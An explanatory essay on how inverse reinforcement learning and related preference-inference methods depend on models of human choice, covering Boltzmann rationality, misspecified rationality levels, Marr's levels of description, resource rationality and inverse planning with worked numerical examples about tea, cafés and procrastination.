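# Psychological and neural models of human choice in learning human preferences

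## Why does inferring what people want need a model of how they choose?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists apply it to records of purchases and careers, psychologists to choices in the laboratory, and computer scientists, who mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), to anything from driving data to clicks. AI safety researchers took it up because nobody knows how to list everything people care about, and a machine that learned this by watching people would not need the list. Wants never appear in the data, so every method assumes a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with given wants and beliefs. The rule can treat people as slightly noisy optimisers, describe their memory, attention and biases, or, in principle, simulate their neurons.

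If a person walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that the person knew the opening hours has to conclude that they did not go for a drink and probably wanted a walk. An observer who allows for a false belief can explain the same trip by thirst. Steinhardt and Evans give this example in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. That person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and the observed behavior would be the same in each case.

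### Rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the person being at home at six o'clock with the café closed. An *action* is something the person can do in that state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action to represent how much the person wants it. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, whereas IRL infers the reward function from observed actions and a description of the environment. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng supplied algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

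The usual reason to infer a reward rather than copy a policy is that the reward still applies when circumstances change. If a café moves across town, a copied policy leads to the old address, whereas a machine that knows the person wants a drink can plan a new route. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with its older counterpart in economics and gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data reveal little about what a lower one would do. Economists who had estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars could simulate tax rates that nobody had tried. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

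The trouble is that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour whatsoever, since every policy is then equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Less trivial cases are easy to build. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described an agent that keeps choosing an action which returns it to its starting place with probability 0.4 and takes it to either of two other places with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three places would explain the habit. Their response was to stop looking for a single answer and to compute a probability for every candidate reward function R by Bayes' rule:

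P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(action | state, R)

The left side is the probability of R after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and P(R) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave R before seeing them. The product has one factor for each observed action, which is the probability that a person who wants R would take that action in that situation. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood, and it is the choice model. More data does not remove the need for a choice model, because every new observation enters the calculation through it.

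Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the factors together by assuming that the person's policy does not change over time and that the person is trying to collect reward, not merely exploring.

### Boltzmann rationality

One could let the likelihood be 1 for the best action and 0 for all others. A single slip by the person would then rule out the true reward function for good. Most researchers prefer a rule that forgives, in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. This is Boltzmann rationality, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, find in wide use across psychology, economics and AI:

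P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The parameter β sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the choices get closer to optimal. When one action leads to others, its value includes the rewards the person can expect later, so a dull walk to get a drink is valued partly for the drink. This rule is still the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the "standard" model.

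Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone, coffee is worth 1, and β = 1. The probability that they choose tea is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 ÷ 10.11, which is about 73%. Only the gap between the values matters, so the probability would be the same if tea were worth 102 and coffee 101.

An observer who sees the person choose tea over coffee on 73% of mornings can try to infer how much more the person values tea. The odds of tea are about 2.7 to 1, and under the Boltzmann rule the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1, equals β times the gap in value. If the observer assumes β = 1, the gap is 1. Assuming that the person chooses more carefully, with β = 2, gives a gap of 0.5 from the same choices, and assuming β = 0.5 gives a gap of 2. Another ten years of observations would not show which gap is right, because the choices determine only the product of β and the gap.

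A wrong β is not very serious when there is only one kind of choice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, given unlimited data, the learner still ranks all policies correctly and only the scale of the inferred reward is off. The error becomes serious when β varies from one kind of choice to another. Suppose our tea drinker picks drinks with care (β = 2) and train seats in a hurry (β = 0.5), and takes the preferred option 73% of the time in both. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that the drink and the seat matter equally, when the seat actually matters four times as much.

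Assuming the wrong β can also distort the inferred reward when there are few observations. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that many papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. They simulated people giving a handful of responses in small grid worlds and found that assuming too high a β damaged the inferred reward much more than assuming too low a β. To see why, suppose the tea drinker takes coffee one morning. At β = 1 that choice had a probability of 27%, so it barely changes the observer's beliefs. At β = 5 it had a probability of under 1%, so the observer all but discards the correct hypothesis after a single choice.

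The usual defence of the Boltzmann rule is mathematical rather than psychological. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the rule that assumes the least (has maximum entropy) about a person whose choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. That is a fair default for an observer who knows nothing else about the chooser. Often the observer knows more, such as what the person believes, and the café example shows how much this can change the inference. The person is equally likely at the start to be thirsty or a walker. A thirsty person values the drink at 3 and the walk at −1, while a walker values the walk at 1 and does not care about the drink. Staying at home is worth 0, and β = 1. If the choice model assumes the person knows the café is closed, a thirsty person would set out with probability 0.27 and a walker with probability 0.73, so an observer who sees the person set out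 is 73% confident that they are a walker. If the model instead assumes the person believes the café is open, the trip is worth 2 to a thirsty person, who would set out with probability 0.88, and the same observation makes thirst the more likely explanation, at 55%.

People may also be unsure of their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, which breaks both of the assumptions that Ramachandran and Amir made. What an observer can infer then depends on how the viewer learns. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, they can find out which option is best, but there is provably no general method for finding out by how much. The observer can also recover the values, up to a constant, if the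 viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that converge on the truth. This is possible because, in the Boltzmann model, how often someone picks a worse option shows how much worse it is. If someone always chose tea over coffee, an observer couldn't tell how strongly they preferred it. Recovering the values this way therefore relies heavily on the exact form of people's errors.

These apparent errors may not be errors at all. Rawat and Rust show that economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their models, the person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer sees less than the person does. For example, the person may have had a reason for choosing coffee on some mornings, perhaps a bad night, that the data didn't record.

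Both readings predict the same 73%, but a machine that served tea every day would help under only one of them. If the coffees were slips, the person was getting an average value of 1.73, and the machine would raise it to 2. If the person chose coffee for unseen reasons, and unseen reasons average out to zero for each drink, the person was already getting about 2.31, and the machine would lower it to 2.

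### The easy goal inference problem

More data may not settle such matters, as a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests. A learner has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the *easy* goal inference problem because it assumes away everything that makes the real problem hard in practice, but he still considers it wide open.

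In the table, the tea drinker's entry for a given morning might be 73% tea and 27% coffee. Other entries would cover every possible history of mornings, rainy days, or a conversation about caffeine. No entry is labelled as a mistake. The person might tell an interviewer that the coffees were lapses, but that reply is just more behaviour covered by the table, and someone has to decide how far to trust it.

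Machine learning can normally avoid such decisions by choosing the model that predicts best. Predictive accuracy is not enough here, because a system that chooses actions using a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour does only what the person would have done. In Christiano's words, this gets "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". That is enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate someone, where it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the true one so long as the copy performs well, from using it to find out what the person really wants. But much of the appeal of advanced AI is that it might run a company or design a city better than the available experts. To do better than people by their own standards, a system has to depart from what they would do, and its model of their errors determines where it departs. The system drops whatever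 that model classes as error and pursues the rest with more skill than the person ever had. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), shows why it is hard to learn the error model from the same behaviour. Many pairings of a reward function with a way of acting on it produce the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations does not in general pick out the right pair.

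A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to predict the moves in transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. Low-temperature sampling made this possible. It chooses the likeliest moves more often than the players did, which filters out blunders that only a few players make. I think this amounts to an unstated error model, in which rare choices are mistakes, rather than a counterexample to Christiano.

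The assumption suits chess. For the tea drinker, it implies that tea is the right choice every day, which may be right or wrong depending on why the person sometimes drank coffee. It also doesn't correct for mistakes that most people share, such as leaving a tedious task until the last possible day.

Christiano grants that a crude error model can be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Later work supports this. Researchers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, and the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers mostly know where they are going and their wrong turns are easy to recognise, but when people set policy for a city, their goals are less clear and their mistakes are harder to identify.

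Christiano doubts that, in wider domains, describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He suspects that the answer from cognitive science may be that the question was not well defined. That may be too pessimistic, because people constantly guess one another's aims from far less than a complete description of behaviour and do much better than chance, so workable assumptions about error must exist in some form. It is much less clear whether anyone can state those assumptions precisely enough for a machine, or whether they would still hold for larger decisions than the ones people are used to interpreting.

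Nobody expects a choice model to be free of error. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether sound inference needs a highly accurate model or only a roughly accurate one. The answer may depend on the terms in which the model describes the person. For example, a false belief about opening hours is easy to express in terms of beliefs and desires, hard to express as a statistical summary of behaviour, and harder still to find in neural activity. We therefore need to ask both how detailed the model must be and which terms it should use.

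## At what levels can a human choice be described?

Suppose the tea drinker orders a coffee one Tuesday. The simplest description of this choice is their policy for that morning, which gives tea a probability of 73% and coffee 27%. An observer can estimate these probabilities by recording situations and choices, without assuming that the choices are good. Engineers call this black-box knowledge because it covers only inputs and outputs. It predicts well where records are plentiful. But it doesn't explain why the tea drinker chose coffee, so it is of little help in predicting what they will order on the first morning that the price of coffee doubles.

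A psychological model takes the person's wants, beliefs and any biases as inputs, and again outputs a probability for each drink. Perhaps the tea drinker wrongly believed that the café had run out of tea. As in the closed café example, a false belief makes preferences harder to infer, and Evans points out in the thesis *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015) that inefficient plans do the same. Once an observer has separated wants, beliefs and plans, they can change one and keep the rest. For example, they can correct the belief about the tea and use the model to predict what the same person would order instead. The model doesn't describe how the person reaches the decision or how long that takes.

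A process model describes the steps that lead to a choice. In evidence-accumulation models, the person gathers small pieces of evidence for one option or the other and stops when one is far enough ahead. If each passing thought favours tea with probability 62% and coffee with probability 38%, and the person orders as soon as either drink leads by two thoughts, they will order tea 73% of the time, after about four thoughts on average. Someone who waited for a lead of four would order tea 88% of the time and need about twelve thoughts. Doubling β from 1 to 2 in the Boltzmann rule has the same effect on the choices, so a difference in β that looks like a difference in noise may really reflect how large a lead the person waits for. The model takes the strength of the evidence and the required lead as inputs, and it predicts timing as well as choices. It does not explain why the thoughts favour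 tea.

A neural model describes the order as a pattern of activity in cells. The inputs are the connections between neurons, their present state and signals from the senses. The output is more activity, which ends in the muscles that pronounce the word "coffee". *From decisions to aesthetic values in cognitive neuroscience* (Sepulveda Delgado) describes work from 1989 on monkeys making difficult visual judgements. The activity of even single neurons in a part of the visual cortex that processes motion tracked the variation in the monkeys' decisions. But researchers still have to infer which activity represents wanting coffee, and *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) notes that there is weaker evidence than researchers once thought that brains represent the values of actions at all.

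### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting such descriptions comes from *Vision* (1982), a book by David Marr on how brains and machines see. Marr explains it with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how the machine adds. It might use decimal digits and work from right to left, carrying whenever a column passes nine. The level of *implementation* covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. For example, a child doing sums on paper may follow the same algorithm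 as the register.

Marr thought that these levels constrain one another only loosely. The number three is not definitive, and an earlier version in Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four. *Vision* advises taking the computational level seriously first, because studying only neurons would explain perception about as well as studying only feathers would explain flight.

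Most IRL follows this advice, intentionally or not. The Boltzmann rule describes the ideal solution to the problem of getting reward and adds noise. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how an observer works out other people's social preferences. Its model is explicitly at the computational level, with no claim that brains do the calculation the same way. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, keeps the form of the ideal solution but allows gains and losses to count differently and lets people distort probabilities, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. Rules of thumb and evidence accumulation are algorithms. Despite its name, an artificial neural network that learns to predict choices is usually a summary of behaviour, because its units need not correspond to anything in a brain.

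People's particular mistakes are hard to fit into a purely computational description, which contains only a goal and the ideal way to reach it. Marr observes that different algorithms fail in very different ways when a task strains them or vital information is missing. Failures of this kind convinced Marr and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the views from two eyes. Leaving out such mistakes is a problem for preference inference, which depends heavily on the model of error.

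The comparison with the cash register also fails in one respect. Marr could work out what the register is for by asking what a fair bill looks like, but nobody has a similar specification for a person. Christiano remarks that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers hope to learn about preferences.

### The intentional stance

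In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) sorts descriptions by how people use them to make predictions. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as intended. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or chips. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, they could no longer assume it would work as intended and would need the physical stance. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They assume it has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been in a position to learn and what matters to it, and the desires it ought to have, starting with basics such as survival, food and comfort. They then predict that it will do whatever would serve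 those desires if its beliefs were true.

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian with a perfect command of physics. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks them to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will arrive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. In Dennett's view, a Martian who saw only the physics would miss something real. A stockbroker could order the same 500 shares with many different finger movements, and the market would respond the same way. Wants and beliefs can therefore pick out what stays the same when the physical details change, which is encouraging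 for anyone trying to infer preferences.

Dennett goes further and holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. Irrationality is a problem for this method, which starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption as needed. Dennett's essay leaves out the details of how to do this. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe or want. These are among the cases where a machine built to help people would most need to know what they believe and want.

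Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related objection. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a formal model fits, not an objective property that anyone can measure. This seems too strong where an experimenter can tell the possible goals apart, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food, although there will always be more possible goals than experiments can distinguish.

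Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person could predict behavior about equally well, but he considers radically different ones a negligible worry in practice. The rules of the intentional stance make this easier to believe, because an observer who follows them starts with the desires that people ought to have. A learning algorithm has no such rule unless someone writes it in, and without one, nothing excludes the rival pairings in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

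### Making good use of limited thought

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, add a level between Marr's computational and algorithmic ones. At this level, people do as well as they can with limited time and mental effort. The modeller first states the problem and its ideal solution, then proposes some basic mental operations and what each one costs. The next job is to work out the best way of using those operations. Finally, the modeller compares the result with what people do and revises the assumptions. Griffiths and colleagues call the method *resource-rational analysis*, and it scores a sequence of mental operations c by the *value of computation*:

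VOC(c) = E[ the highest value of E(Q(s, a) | B) over all actions a ] − cost(c)

Here s is the current situation, Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in that situation, and B is the person's belief after thinking. The outer E averages over the beliefs that thinking might lead to. Thinking is worthwhile as long as the improvement in the eventual choice outweighs the resources it uses.

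Suppose that the better drink varies from morning to morning, and that tea is better on 73% of them. Our tea drinker can choose only by recalling past mornings at random and ordering the drink that was better on most of them. With one recollection, they order tea 73% of the time and get the better drink 61% of the time. Two more recollections would raise their chance of getting the better drink only to 65%. If the better drink is worth 1 and the effort of each recollection subtracts 0.05, they should stop after one. Their coffee orders then result from sensibly limiting effort, which is a third explanation besides slips and unseen reasons. A machine that could recall many mornings with little effort would serve tea every day and be right 73% of the time.

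The example simplifies an analysis by Vul and colleagues, which Griffiths and colleagues describe. Over a wide range of realistic assumptions about how long each sample takes, the best number of samples was surprisingly close to one. Griffiths and colleagues report a similar result for *anchoring*, people's tendency to start from a first guess and adjust it too little. An efficient thinker would do the same if every adjustment took time.

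On the website Edge, Griffiths compares the wider problem to a parent trying to work out from a toddler's very strange pattern of actions what the toddler wants. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent AI safety proposals have adopted resource rationality for much the same reason, since the people AI systems serve have limited cognitive abilities.

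The framework cannot yet be used directly in Bayes' rule. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) points out that the best-known later statement of the framework, Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), does not specify a joint probability distribution over what an observer sees and what stays hidden, so each modeller has to supply a likelihood. *More Than Irrational* (2025), from a neighbouring tradition, models people with bounded memory so that an observer can try to infer their limits along with their goals. Another risk is that modellers will keep revising their assumptions about the mental resources a decision uses until the predictions fit. With enough freedom to do this, they can make almost any habit look like an efficient use of those resources.

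### The pilot who hits back

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental process behind it, which the video does not show.

Suppose a pilot who wanted to hurt the attacker would choose to strike 90% of the time, and one who preferred restraint would do so 20% of the time. An observer who starts at 50% between the two, and who treats the blow as a deliberate choice, becomes 82% confident that the pilot wanted to hurt the attacker. If the blow was a reflex that both kinds of pilot share, the observer should stay at 50%.

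*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a model in which a person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. If the pilot acts on reflex half the time, and the reflex is to strike in 95% of cases, the observer's confidence is 62%. That confidence now depends on how often people act on reflex, which the video does not show either.

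To learn human values from video, a learner needs software that labels the frames with actions, and an off-the-shelf labeller might simply record "hits attacker". If the learner treats every labelled action as a choice, it assumes that the blow was a choice before it infers anything about values. Steinhardt and Evans argue that the learner cannot correct this assumption from the data, since it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions. A brain recording might show that the blow came from a fast circuit with little deliberation. Someone would still have to decide whether a fast reaction can express a value, and many people would say that it does when a parent grabs a child who is about to fall.

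### Accurate enough and fast enough

A choice model can be accurate in two ways. It passes a *prediction test* if it correctly predicts what people will choose in new situations. The situations have to be new because false models can do well on old ones. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. But if the person is offered a shortcut to the goal, the model wrongly predicts that they will keep doing the task.

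A model of human choice passes a *regret test* if acting on the reward function inferred with that model turns out well for the person. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy, measured by the true reward function. If tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, a machine that serves coffee every day has a regret of 1 per day.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of situations, yet most of us would not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. Conversely, a model that predicts tea every morning is wrong on the 27% of mornings when the person chooses coffee, but if those choices were slips, a machine that follows the model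 and serves tea has zero regret.

The regret test is harder to apply because it requires knowing the true reward function. Researchers know this function for a simulated person because they wrote it. For a real person, they need a normative assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply it. Steinhardt and Evans discuss one possible assumption, that the choices people make after a lot of reflection can be trusted, on the premise that this effort brings decisions closer to what people value.

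An accurate model also has to be *tractable*, meaning that a computer can run it as many times as inference requires. Rawat and Rust explain that inference involves solving the person's decision problem repeatedly, in search of the reward function whose implied behaviour best matches the data. A simulation that takes an hour to predict one person's choices may be fine for a single forecast, but using it to test 100,000 reward functions one after another would take more than eleven years.

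### How much detail is worth having?

Coarse models are more tractable and need less data, since a model with few unknown quantities can learn something from a handful of choices. They are also easier for people to check. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* every component has a psychological meaning, so someone could look at the model's estimate of how much they care about fairness and object to it, which they couldn't do with a list of firing rates. Coarse models also generalise well. Ho and Griffiths point out that once you know how much someone values each outcome, expected utility theory gives a prediction in any new environment, whereas with a long list of biases you have to guess which one will matter there.

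Marr's gas analogy seems to support describing human choice coarsely, but it applies only to errors that average out. Physicists can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without writing an equation for every particle, because the particles' individual motions average out. Some human errors do too, but people who put off tedious work keep erring in the same direction. A model that treats the delay as noise will underestimate how much they care about the work.

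The main argument for finer models is that they can avoid such false assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A learner whose model leaves out forgetting may infer that the person intends to reset passwords over and over.

Finer models can also use more evidence. In a study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked longer at the snacks they valued more. The researchers explained this by assuming that each moment of looking gives a noisy sample of a snack's value, and that people look where another sample would most help the decision. Under such a model, the time someone spends looking at the crisps is evidence of how much they like them, even if they choose the chocolate.

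Ho and Griffiths suggest that an engineer may care less about the exact mechanism of a decision than about predicting decisions well in other contexts. That is reasonable if prediction is the goal, but less convincing for a learner that has to act on what it infers, because a model can correctly predict a blow without distinguishing a violent pilot from a startled one. But a more detailed model also needs more assumptions, such as how much effort it takes to remember something or how often people act on reflex, and each of them can be wrong. It is probably best to start with a coarse model and add a mechanism only where leaving it out would lead the learner to take a mistake for a preference, as with the forgotten passwords.

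## How are preferences inferred through a psychological model of choice?

An observer infers preferences by running a psychological model in reverse, using Bayes' rule to find the wants and beliefs that best explain the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) call this *inverse planning* in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They proposed that people work out one another's goals this way, and tested the idea with films of dots moving through simple mazes.

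The sixteen volunteers in the first experiment were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. The film paused partway through, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each step carries a small penalty, so the alien tends to take short routes, though it occasionally slips according to the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a wall with a gap stands between the alien and goal B. If the alien walks around the wall, B becomes less likely, because going through the gap would have been shorter. If the wall has no gap, the same path is no evidence against B. The volunteers' ratings showed the same difference.

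A model in which each alien keeps a single goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, while one in which aliens occasionally change goals had a correlation of 0.97. The single-goal model can treat a change of direction only as noise. Its best-fitting β was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the other model, so leaving out goal changes made the aliens look more erratic. A crude rule based only on the alien's latest move had a correlation of 0.96, so modelling planning in full mattered less than the first two correlations suggest.

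Baker and colleagues assumed that the aliens knew the whole maze and, apart from slips, planned perfectly. Real people often have incomplete knowledge and plan imperfectly, and they tend to make the same errors repeatedly.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended inverse planning to people who have false beliefs and give in to temptation. In the model, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when they see something new, and plans accordingly.

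Temptation enters through *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and proportionally less over each later one:

value now = U ÷ (1 + k × d)

Here U is the value of the reward when it arrives, d is the delay, and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they would rather wait the extra day if both payments are a month away. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, in which value shrinks by the same proportion each day, never produces such a reversal.

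The discount formula does not settle how people plan, because a plan depends on what they expect to do later. A *naive* person expects their future self to weigh things up as they do today. A *sophisticated* person correctly predicts that they will be tempted. Evans and colleagues describe both types with the Boltzmann rule and a formula for the expected value, EU, of an action:

P(action a in state s, at delay d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

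EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) ÷ (1 + k × d) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts a′ by applying the choice rule at delay d + 1, which is how the decision looks from today. A sophisticated person applies the rule at delay 0, which is how the decision will look when they make it. When they act, both types use d = 0.

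Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people, Alice and Beth, who are looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets. To use invented numbers, suppose that k = 1 per minute, a donut is worth 4 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 10. One donut shop is two minutes from the start. The café is five minutes from the start, and the direct route to it passes a second branch of the donut shop after three minutes.

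At the start, the café is worth 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, and the nearer donut is worth 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth the full 4 and the café, now two minutes away, is worth 3.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth only 1 from the start, so she takes a six-minute route to the café that avoids the shop and is worth 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43.

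If the two donut shops are equally good, no set of preferences would lead a rational person to take Alice's path. Someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and someone who wanted the café would have walked on.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

An observer who sees only the path has to infer the person's rewards, their initial beliefs, k, the noise β, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Evans and colleagues give every value within a fixed range the same prior probability, then compute a joint posterior, which gives the probability of each combination of values. The combinations matter because the observer's conclusion about the person's tastes depends on their conclusion about the person's biases.

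Under the posterior, the two most probable explanations for Alice's path are that she is very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. With the numbers above and k fixed at 1, the café's value must be between 8 and 12. Beth's detour gives a range of about 9.3 to 12, since above 12 she could safely have walked past the donuts. An observer who knows the bias can therefore infer that Alice prefers the café, even though her trip ended in a donut.

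Beth may have acted on a false belief. Her detour also leads towards a noodle shop. If the shop is closed but Beth did not know this, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. When the observer is unsure whether she knew, the posterior links her tastes to her beliefs, so the more confident the observer is that she thought the shop was open, the more they should think she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her path is not evidence of whether she likes noodles.

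In a third case, the same person goes out three times and ends up getting a donut twice and going to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the café trip was a detour like Beth's. This probability rises if the observer initially considers high noise less likely.

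To judge whether these inferences were sensible, the researchers compared them with people's own. They first showed 120 people either Alice's or Beth's path, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations based on a wish for variety or a simple liking for donuts or long walks.

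Without the earlier trips, the results were more mixed. The 31 people who explained Alice's path in their own words often suggested that she did not know about the nearer donut shop, and the 40 who explained Beth's often suggested that she thought the noodle shop was open. For each path, the same three explanations ranked highest in the model and among participants. In the model, temptation scored lower than false beliefs and tastes because it explains the path only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

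The three-trip case gives the weakest support. Of 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and an even split is within the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points. The result still counts against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever they choose most often.

These comparisons show that the model's inferences about strangers roughly match people's. This is useful, but it doesn't show that either set of inferences is correct. The paths were drawings, so there was no real preference for the café to check the inferences against. People may also share mistaken ideas about why others act as they do. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

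### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans use the same kind of model in an example where assuming rationality makes the observer confident in a wrong conclusion. Another Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or relaxes at no cost. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which falls slightly with each day of delay. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer knows the cost of the work and has to infer R.

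A perfectly rational Alice would never behave like this. If R is greater than 1, she should work on the first day, since the work takes the same effort on any day and delay only reduces the reward. If R is less than 1, she should never work. An observer who assumes rationality plus noise can therefore explain a day of waiting only by concluding that Alice doesn't care enough about the task or that she made a mistake.

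*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, contains a version with specific numbers. R is equally likely to be 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the observer starts out 87.5% confident that the task is worth doing for Alice. Each day of delay reduces the reward by 0.1, and β ranges from 0.1 (almost random) to 1,000 (almost perfect).

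If R is 0.5 and Alice chooses carefully, she is almost certain to wait every day. If R is higher, she waits only by mistake, and even if she chose almost at random, she would make that mistake six days in a row only about 1% of the time. Six days of waiting therefore raise the probability that R is 0.5 from 12.5% to about 97%, and eight days raise it above 99%. When Alice has one chance left, the textbook's rational model gives a 0.5% probability that she will do the task.

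Then Alice does the work. If she chose carefully, she would have done it immediately or not at all, depending on whether she cared. Only nearly random choice fits all nine days, and random choices reveal very little about R, so the model's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day.

The alternative model allows Alice to be a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose k = 2 per day and R = 4. Working today is worth 4 ÷ 3 − 1, or 0.33. Planning to work tomorrow is worth 3.9 ÷ 5 − 1 ÷ 3, or 0.45, because the delay shrinks the nearby cost more than the later reward. So she waits, and she makes the same choice each day until the ninth, when she can no longer put the work off. The reward has fallen to 3.2 by then, but working is still worth 3.2 ÷ 3 − 1, or 0.07, so she does it.

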